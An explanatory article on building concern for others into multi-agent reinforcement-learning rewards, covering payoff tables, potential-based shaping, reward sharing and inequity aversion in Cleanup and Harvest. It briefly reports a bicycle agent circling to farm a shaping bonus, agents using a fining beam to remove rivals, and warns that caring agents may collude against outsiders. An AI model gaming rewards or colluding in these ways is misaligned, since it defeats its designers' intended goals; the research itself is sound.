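# Building concern for others into the rewards of AI agents as a way to control groups of them

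## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what it means to shape a reward

An other-regarding term is a part of an AI agent's reward that depends on how other agents are doing. Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error have no such term, so each agent's reward depends only on what happens to that agent. When many of them share an environment, they can all end up worse off than necessary because each acts on its own reward alone. To address this, a designer can add a share of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, subtract something when payoffs are unequal, or count losses more heavily than gains. Several of these terms began in behavioural economics as descriptions of how people treat one another, and machine-learning researchers later turned them into training signals. The hope is that a designer can steer the group by changing its members' rewards, even without being able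 to dictate their every action.

An agent's material payoff is the reward it receives from the environment before the designer adds anything. In a social dilemma, each agent increases its own material payoff by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if they all do so.

### Three small games

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

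A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome for the players. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means getting 5 instead of 3. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector, which means getting 0 instead of 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, and rearranging its four payoffs gives two games that each have only one. In the Stag Hunt, which has only fear, two hunters can bring down a stag only together,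 while either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, which has only greed, two drivers race towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperator facing a defector | Defector facing a cooperator | Both defect | Motive to defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | 0 | 5 | 1 each | Greed and fear | Both defect |
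| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 0 | 3 | 1 each | Fear | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 3 each | 1 | 5 | 0 each | Greed | One cooperates and the other defects, either way round |

With these payoffs, a stag hunter does better by cooperating only if the chance that the partner cooperates is above one third. Two hunters who trust each other get 5 each, two who don't trust each other get 1 each, and both outcomes are stable. In Chicken, one driver should clearly swerve, but the payoffs don't determine which. (Stag Hunt and Chicken each have a third equilibrium too, in which each player cooperates with probability one third.) The payoffs are therefore enough to predict what self-interested players do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the other two games.

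### Agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent learns from experience rather than from a given payoff table. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to collect more reward in total. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is the agent's return. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

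Such an agent can learn to cooperate without any concern for its partner. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with γ = 0.9, against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Steady cooperation earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30 in total, while steady defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Against a partner that always cooperates, the same agent learns to defect every time. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found both behaviours in Q-learners, using a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. A cooperative record is therefore weak evidence of a cooperative reward, since it may only reflect the partners the agent has met.

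A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, from one player to several, and extends games like the Prisoner's Dilemma from one situation to many (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the agents' combined actions change the state, and a separate reward for each agent. In most of the experiments, each agent also sees only part of the state. Equilibrium is defined in the same way as before, but for whole policies instead of single choices. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to groups of language-model agents, whose possible actions include anything they can write.

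Two complications come with the larger model. When all agents learn at once, the environment keeps shifting under each of them, because the others are part of it. Nothing then guarantees that they settle on the best equilibrium when there are several. The second complication is that a Markov game has no button marked "cooperate". Hughes and colleagues deal with this by sorting policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set and comparing the average returns of each as the number of cooperators changes. They plot the comparison as a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three things hold:

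- Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect.
- A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- Defectors out-earn cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases.

Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma intertemporal if defection also brings the most reward in the short run. Such a dilemma is harder for a learning agent, which must connect a small gain now with a collapse hundreds of steps later.

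### Cleanup and Harvest

The two standard tests are small video games in which agents collect apples worth 1 each on a grid. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used to study a penalty for inequality, five agents share the grid, and each sees a window of 15 by 15 squares.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and a river some way off fills with waste. New waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it reaches that level. Every episode starts just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples, while everyone in the field benefits from its work. Economists call this a public goods dilemma.

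In Harvest, an apple grows back only if others remain near it, and the odds depend on how many. With three or more apples within two squares, an empty spot regrows with probability 0.05 per step, so after 20 steps on average. The average wait is 50 steps with two neighbours and 200 with one. With none, the spot stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. This makes Harvest a commons dilemma, in which agents cooperate by leaving apples alone rather than by doing a job, as in Cleanup.

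Agents in both worlds also carry a fining beam. A hit deducts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the target's, while a miss deducts nothing. Each hit therefore cancels the reward from 51 apples, so a group that keeps its trees alive through constant fines may earn less than its full orchard suggests. The beam works differently in other versions. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a hit also removes the target for 25 steps, and cleaning carries a penalty of 1. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a Harvest whose beam temporarily removes rivals, and cites earlier research in which agents learned to use it to thin out the competition, leaving the few still in play to live off the regrowth. The orchard then survives because some agents cannot reach it, not because they have learned restraint. Results from different versions, and any single score, therefore need careful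 interpretation.

To check that their worlds are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents that were each made either to cooperate or to defect. In Harvest, they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse patches. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The returns from different mixes of cooperators and defectors met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma. "Cooperation" in this test means whatever the modified environment enforced, which is a reasonable but narrow stand-in.

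Cleanup and Harvest are still widely used. Cleanup is part of Melting Pot 2.0, a suite of multi-agent test environments, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses it to study altruistic agents. The dilemmas have not become trivial for stronger agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) added hidden rules to both worlds and tested eight language models in them, each as a team of five copies. Every team eventually exhausted the shared apples in the Harvest version, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in the Cleanup version.

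Some systems score well in these worlds without facing the dilemma. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a single program controls every agent on the grid. Any cooperation comes from one optimiser finding a good joint plan, so the result doesn't show whether agents with separate rewards would follow it.

### Bonuses that leave the game as it was

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines reward shaping in the strict sense as training an agent on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is a bonus, while still judging it by R alone. The bonus is usually meant to speed up learning. If the agent receives R only at the end of a long task, bonuses along the way help the agent find it.

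A carelessly designed extra reward can lead an agent to pursue that reward instead of the task. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for progress. The agent rode in circles and kept collecting the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. A move from state s to state s' then earns

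F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Take γ as 1 for simplicity. A move from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 10 earns 5, and the way back costs 5, so a full circle earns nothing. With discounting, the same cancellation happens along any path. The potential of each state on the way enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the starting point is left:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀).

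The potential must stay bounded, and in tasks that end it should be zero at the end. Because the agent cannot change its starting state, the bonus then shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to groups. When the policies of all other agents are fixed, the bonus still subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy the remaining agent could follow, so its best responses do not change. Since this is true for each agent, the equilibria do not change either. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a Q-learner with such a bonus behaves exactly like one that receives no bonus but has the potentials added to its initial estimates.

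Lu and colleagues proved the same invariance independently and added a converse, that any bonus without the potential form changes the equilibria of some game. In their example, an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour, and a bonus without the potential form can give some amount Δ more for the detour than for the direct road. If the true reward favours the direct road by half of Δ, the agent should go straight, but with the bonus it takes the detour. The converse guarantees only that some such game exists, so these bonuses can still be harmless in particular settings. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in deterministic games, for example, a new reward that preserves the ordering given by the old one also preserves the equilibria.

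A bonus can change what agents learn to do even if it leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners on a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they differ. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Without a bonus, the learners reached the matching outcome 72% of the time. A potential-based bonus raised this to 100% when it favoured matching and lowered it to 0% when it favoured mismatching. In the second case the agents learned to take the safe 9, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then tried a bonus without the potential form, which gave 10 for entering the gamble and 30 for a mismatch. Mismatching now brought a total of 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing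 safe, and the agents learned to mismatch.

### Why concern for others changes the game

The simplest other-regarding reward is an agent's own payoff plus w times another agent's payoff. The prosocial weight w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values both payoffs equally.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) describes which changes to a player's payoffs never affect how it should play in a game played once. A designer can multiply the payoffs by a positive number and add any amount that depends only on what the opponents choose. For example, paying a player 10 dollars whenever its opponent picks a certain move doesn't change how the player should play, because the player doesn't control that move. An other-regarding term does not meet this condition in a social dilemma, where by definition an agent's actions affect the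 other agent's payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. When one player switches from defection to cooperation, the other player's payoff rises from 0 to 3 if the other cooperates, and from 1 to 5 if the other defects. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of 1, both value the sum of the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The weights change the game the agents are playing without changing the material payoffs.

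The same holds in Markov games. Over a whole episode, the term adds w times the other agent's return, whereas a potential-based bonus would add the same total whatever the agent did. In Cleanup, an agent that clears the river raises the return of everyone in the field, so the total the term adds depends on what the agent does. That is why the term can lead agents to clean the river.

There are exceptions. If two agents' payoffs already rise and fall in exact proportion, the term merely rescales them. A very small weight may also be too weak to move the equilibria of a given game. (Tewolde proves that no other transformation is always harmless, but only for changes computed from a player's own payoff, so that theorem does not settle the matter for other-regarding terms. The worked example does.)

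A designer might prefer to keep the guarantee and use only potentials. That can be enough when a good equilibrium exists and the learners just need help finding it, as in a Stag Hunt that unfolds over many steps. Babes and colleagues tried this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation can also be stable. They derived a potential from a cooperative equilibrium and gave it to one of two Q-learners. This raised the 25th percentile of final average reward per round, measured across runs, from about 1.5 to about 2.25. But the potential had not changed the agent's aim, and when paired with a partner that always cooperated, the same shaped agent learned to exploit it and earned 3.97 of a possible 4. An agent that gave its partner's reward a weight of 1 would have cooperated, since under those payoffs mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it and exploitation 4. Potentials don't help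 in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and no potential can remove it.

A designer who adds an other-regarding term thus can no longer rely on the invariance theorems, or work out what the agents will do by analyzing only the original game. For each term, we then need to know whether it makes the group safer, both for its members and for outsiders, and whether a designer can predict what the group will do.

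Members' outcomes have to be measured by material payoff, since an agent with a weight of 1 can have a higher reward simply because its reward includes more terms. Hughes and colleagues track the average return, its equality across agents, and how late in the episode the rewards arrive, which shows whether the resource lasted. None of these measures covers outsiders, meaning anyone whom the group affects but whose welfare is in none of its members' other-regarding terms. Cleanup and Harvest contain no outsiders, so success in them does not rule out that agents who care for one another will collude at an outsider's expense.

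How predictable agents are is separate from how well they do. Selfish agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma are perfectly predictable but do badly. If an added reward term turns that game into something like a Stag Hunt, the best stable outcome improves, but the designer now has to consider two stable outcomes, and which one the agents reach may depend on their first guesses and on luck in training.

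## Giving an agent a share in others' rewards

The prosocial weight w sets how much an agent values another's payoff relative to its own. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect at w = 0 and both cooperate at w = 1. Some weights in between turn the dilemma into a different game with its own problems, so an intermediate weight need not produce intermediate behavior, such as cooperating half the time.

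### Partial concern in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used so far, an agent's reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating is worthwhile when w is larger than the agent's cost divided by the partner's gain. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the agent 1 and brings the partner 4, so the threshold is 1/4. If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs the agent 2 and brings the partner 3, so the threshold is 2/3. That gives three ranges:

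- Below 1/4, defecting is always better, and the dilemma is unchanged.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. This is Chicken.
- Above 2/3, cooperating is always better.

When w = 1/2, there is one equilibrium in which the first agent defects and the second cooperates, and another in which they swap roles. The defector's material payoff is 5 and the cooperator's is 0. The cooperator has no reason to switch, because defecting would lower its reward from 2.5 to 1.5. The pair's total is 5, up from 2 under mutual defection, but the cooperator is materially worse off than it was then, when it got 1. (In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets about 2.6 on average.) Nothing in the weights or the payoffs determines which agent cooperates. The total is therefore better than under mutual defection, but the designer can't predict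 the outcome in detail, as they could before. Theorists have also found games in which more altruism makes the worst stable outcome worse.

The thresholds change with the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Both thresholds are then 1/3, and the Chicken range disappears. If the payoff for mutual defection is also raised from 1 to 2, cooperation becomes worthwhile at a weight of 1/3 against a cooperator, but only above 1 against a defector. Between those weights, the agents face a Stag Hunt. A designer therefore needs to know the payoffs fairly well to choose a weight, but in a Markov game nobody has a table of them.

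### One prosocial learner in a Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is the easier of these intermediate games because mutual cooperation is already stable and the agents only have to reach it. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a designer who controls only one of the two agents can help them reach it.

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a selfish agent hunts the stag only if it thinks its partner is more than one-third likely to join in. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0 instead of 1, while its partner gets 3 instead of 1, so an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight above 1/2 hunts the stag whatever it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner that learns from experience soon finds that the first agent always hunts the stag, and joins in. Both agents then get 5 instead of 1. The first agent's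 concern for its partner has raised its own material payoff, without its designer changing the partner.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version for two players with two actions each. Raising either agent's weight enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. If one agent's weight is high enough, the pair ends up there from any starting beliefs short of certainty. But the required weight can be extreme. In the game they used for training, an agent that avoids the stag gets 1 whatever its partner does, so hunting alone doesn't help the partner, and no finite weight makes it worthwhile. A weight of 1 still halves how confident the agent must be that its partner will hunt. If a lone hunter loses 2 points, for example, a selfish agent needs a 75% chance that its partner will hunt, and a prosocial one needs 37.5%. In their simulations, making one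 agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed success.

The effect weakens as the game grows. With five agents in a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre made joint hunting much more likely. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in the weak-link game, where each agent's effort reduces its own reward and everyone benefits according to the lowest effort in the group. If all make the same low effort, an agent that tries harder alone lowers its own reward and helps nobody. Every such outcome therefore remains an equilibrium, however much weight the agents give to others' rewards.

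Sharing rewards can also be less effective when agents rarely find the cooperative outcome while exploring. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, so the other agent has to reach it at the same moment by chance. Early in training, the stag mostly gores the agent it is chasing before the other arrives, and even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Making one agent prosocial helped little in this game. It did help in another grid game, where both agents benefit from waiting for plants to ripen, because agents moving at random often find a ripe plant.

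Peysakhovich and Lerer also point out that the partner has to be able to learn. If the partner never adapts, the agent would do better to be selfish, and in a true social dilemma the partner may exploit the agent.

### How much sharing removes a dilemma

A designer who controls all the agents can ask how much concern is enough. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that each keep a share s of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. It defines the answer as the largest s at which cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

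In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates, an agent receives 3 after the exchange by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperation is better only if s is below 3/5. If the partner defects, the agent receives 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so s must be below 4/5. To meet both conditions, each agent must give away more than 2/5 of its reward. Holding 3/5 of one's own payoff and 2/5 of the partner's is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 2/3, the upper threshold found above.

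Exchanging rewards creates the same incentives as adding a reward term, but it also transfers payoffs between the agents. Suppose one agent cooperates and the other defects, with w = 1/2. Under an added term, the cooperator values the defector's 5 but gets nothing itself. If the two had agreed to exchange half their rewards, each would have 2.5. The exchange requires a currency that all agents value equally and a way to make the agreement binding. An added term requires neither, because the designer builds it in.

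The share of its own reward that an agent can keep depends heavily on group size. Suppose that defecting gains an agent 1, while cooperating gives the others a total of 3, split equally among them. Each agent can then keep a share of 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two agents, 1/4 for ten and about 3% for a hundred. The share falls because there are more partners, while the weight on each partner stays at 1/3 of the weight on the agent's own reward. Many designers, however, apply the weight to the average of the others' payoffs instead of their sum. In this game, the weight on the average would have to be 3 for ten agents and 33 for a hundred, so a weight that works for two agents may fail in a large group.

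Sharing equally with everyone can also make agents give away more of their rewards than necessary. If ten agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next agent, equal sharing lets them keep no more than 1/4 of their own rewards. If each agent instead shares only with the one that benefits it, all of them can keep 3/4. For an arbitrary game, Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of sharing with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. It maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others choose. The number of combinations of choices to check doubles with each added agent, and the solving time roughly triples. One example with 17 agents took 86 seconds on a laptop. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) provides test environments where such patterns can be used with learning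 agents. Each agent has a separate weight for each partner, and an experimenter can change the training reward without changing the game's payoffs.

Equal sharing has another limit when the best outcome requires agents to do different things. In one of the three-player examples, the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. With equal exchange, each of the three possible pairs of cooperators can be an equilibrium, so the agents still have to settle which of them won't cooperate. Cleanup poses a similar problem, since somebody must clean while others eat.

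Researchers can't list every choice in such environments, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the share by training agents. They first trained seven agents without any exchange, then lowered s in steps to find where the group recovered. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits and have to leave a bad equilibrium, not just avoid one. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, the group's total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimate for how much agents can keep is between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up (the same game as Cleanup), it is between 0.25 and 0.29. With seven agents, that corresponds to a weight on each other agent of 0.33 to 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 in Clean Up. With only five training runs per setting, the exact limits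 could shift, but both ranges are well below 1, the weight for equal concern.

Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total in a third environment, where agents choose between mushrooms that feed themselves and mushrooms that feed others. This environment turned out not to be a dilemma by the paper's definition, because eating the mushrooms that feed others makes more of them grow, which benefits even a selfish agent in the long run. The agents needed a better learning algorithm, since theirs usually failed to learn this, and more concern for others only made the task harder.

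### Paying every agent the group total

A designer who finds partial weights too delicate might instead give every agent the same reward, the total for the whole group. This sets w = 1 for everyone and removes any conflict of interest. In theory, it always resolves a social dilemma in which each act of cooperation raises the total, but in training it often works badly, and worse as groups grow.

The reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused which reward. When an agent in a group of a hundred picks an apple, the total reward rises by 1, but the other 99 agents are also raising and lowering it for unrelated reasons. If those fluctuations are independent, their combined variance grows in proportion to the number of agents, and so does the number of trials an agent needs to tell a good action from a bad one. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention a milder form of this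 problem for any prosocial reward.

When a team shares one reward, some agents stop contributing. Once a few teammates perform well, another agent's clumsy experiments are more likely to lower the total than to raise it, and it still receives the reward if it does nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem and attributed it to each agent seeing only part of what is going on. It proposed a network that learns to split the team's expected reward into one part per agent, so that each agent can learn from its own part. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that reward-sharing teams can help agents specialise in useful roles, but that large teams perform worse than smaller ones because credit becomes hard to assign.

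In Commons Harvest, seven agents trained with the full team reward together collected less than a single agent trained alone. Willis and colleagues remark that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy and the other six had stayed in an empty corner. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the best results came from the largest share of self-interest that still removed the dilemma. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns what its actions achieve more easily when it has a stronger stake in its own reward. The evidence for this explanation is modest, because the advantage over settings closer to a team reward was small compared with the variation between runs.

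Stronger models still have this problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent difficulty in teams of language models, and reviews methods that estimate how much one agent's message changed what the others did next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains why such a team learns so little from a single reward at the end of a long task. If every message gets equal credit, the one that solved the problem is rewarded no more than routine chatter. Judging an agent that assigns work is harder still, because it requires estimating what would have happened if the work had been divided differently.

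### Concern as an angle

Beyond equal concern lies the agent that cares more about others than about itself. Psychologists describe the whole range with social value orientation, a person's preferred division of benefits between themselves and others, which they write as an angle. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the linear form

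reward = own payoff × cos θ + average payoff of the others × sin θ.

For two agents this is the prosocial weight again, with w = tan θ and the whole reward rescaled. At 0° an agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° it ignores its own. A negative angle makes an agent competitive, so that it gains when others lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the Chicken range runs from about 14° to 34°. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on a video-game version with the same payoffs. Each agent learned either to cooperate or to defect whatever its partner did, and agents with higher angles cooperated more. This fits the thresholds, though none of the four angles falls in the Chicken range.

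In an earlier study, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used the angle differently. They computed the angle formed by the agents' recent rewards, which is the arctangent of the others' average divided by the agent's own. The agent receives its own payoff minus a penalty proportional to the gap between this angle and its target. They call the constant of proportionality w, but it is not the prosocial weight. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° has a reward of 3 and the others average 5, so the actual angle is 59°. If the others' average rises to 6, the angle grows to 63° and the penalty increases. Under the linear form, the same change would have raised the agent's reward. For a 45° agent, the penalty is zero whenever all have the same reward, whether high or low. The agent still does better when all rewards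 are high, but only because its own payoff is higher. Results from one form therefore don't carry over to the other at the same angle.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a variant of Harvest in which a patch dies once agents eat its last apple. In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with four each at 0°, 45° and 90°, and another 80 were mixed, with average angles from 15° to 75°. The table gives the mean total return and, in brackets, an equality score that is 0 if one agent gets everything and 1 if all get the same.

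| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Uniform altruists did well on total return, but a few agents received most of the reward. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but some had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while most served the group. McKee and colleagues see this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, so they used the median return, which a few agents with high returns can't inflate. On average, the median was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

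They credit the mixture of preferences, but the best mixed groups may owe their success to the angle, since they trained no uniform population at 75°. Mixed populations averaging 45° did barely better in Cleanup than uniform ones, with a total of 6. They also set the size of the penalty using trial runs with altruists only, which may have put the other uniform groups at a disadvantage. The angle is also an imprecise control. In the two mixed populations they examined closely, agents with higher angles cleaned more and spared more of the last apples, but behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

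Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found the same split between workers and eaters with a linear term, so it is not specific to the unusual penalty. They gave five agents in Clean Up a reward for the others' average success, measured from the others' true rewards. This produced the most apples of all the methods they compared, 1,530 per episode. The richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In Commons Harvest, almost all the extra apples gained by sharing rewards went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues had chosen these settings for their high totals. That may favour lopsided groups, but a designer who tunes for total output would make the same choice.

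A linear term offers no protection against this, because it treats an apple as equally valuable whoever eats it. Given equal weights, it ranks payoffs of 9 and 1 above payoffs of 4 and 4, since the average is 5 in one case and 4 in the other. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the weighted average with

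(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on the agent's own payoff. At ρ = 1 this is the linear form. As ρ falls, the lower payoff counts for more. At ρ = −1 and a = 1/2, the pair 9 and 1 is worth only 1.8, while 4 and 4 is still worth 4. Agents trained on this reward, applied to the returns they could expect from then on, collected more and shared it more equally than selfish agents or agents with a plain penalty for inequality. Wei and colleagues attribute the contributions to the common good to the altruistic part, and the fact that agents made them mutually to the fairness part.

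## Penalising inequality between agents

A designer can penalise gaps between an agent's payoff and the others' payoffs, instead of adding the others' payoffs to its reward. An agent with this preference, called inequity aversion, is rewarded for the others doing about as well as it does, rather than as well as possible. It can gain when a gap closes, whether the lower payoff rises or the higher one falls.

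### Envy and guilt in one formula

The usual formula comes from behavioural economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted a single model to explain why people in experiments reject unfair offers and pay to punish free riders, yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. In their model, player i in a group of n values the payoffs x₁, …, xₙ at

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

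where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum measures how far the player is behind those who have more, and its weight α stands for envy. The second measures how far the player is ahead of those who have less, and its weight β stands for guilt. Dividing by n − 1 turns each sum into an average, so the penalty doesn't grow just because the group does.

In a group of three, one player has 4 points and the others have 6 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, being 2 points behind the first subtracts 1 × 2/2 = 1, and being 3 points ahead of the second subtracts 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, so the player values the outcome at 4 − 1 − 0.75 = 2.25. The gap of 5 between the other two doesn't count, because players in this model care only about inequality that involves themselves.

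With two players, a richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. At β = 1, the richer player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible, so they required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would be willing to pay a dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

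They also assumed that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Later measurements only partly support this. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for envy (α) and 0.331 for guilt (β). Where a study estimated both, envy was stronger in only about 40% of cases.

### From Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt

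In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequality arises only when one player cooperates and the other defects. An inequity-averse agent's reward is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 5 − 5β ≤ 3, or β ≥ 0.4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the general threshold as the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the resulting gap between the two players' payoffs, which here is 2/5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both agents have a guilt weight β of at least 0.4.

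Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, whatever the weights. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1. Guilt has no effect there because the cooperator is behind, and envy only makes cooperating worse. Two agents with 1 point each are equal, so they incur no inequality penalty. With both equilibria present, the dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, whereas a prosocial weight above 2/3 would leave mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium.

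Envy also makes mutual cooperation harder to reach. With β = 0.6 and no envy, an agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Adding envy with α = 0.6 raises the required confidence to 80%. Fehr and Schmidt also point out that if only one player's guilt passes the threshold, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. A guilty agent facing a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore defects too, whereas in the previous section's Stag Hunt a single prosocial agent could draw a selfish partner into cooperating.

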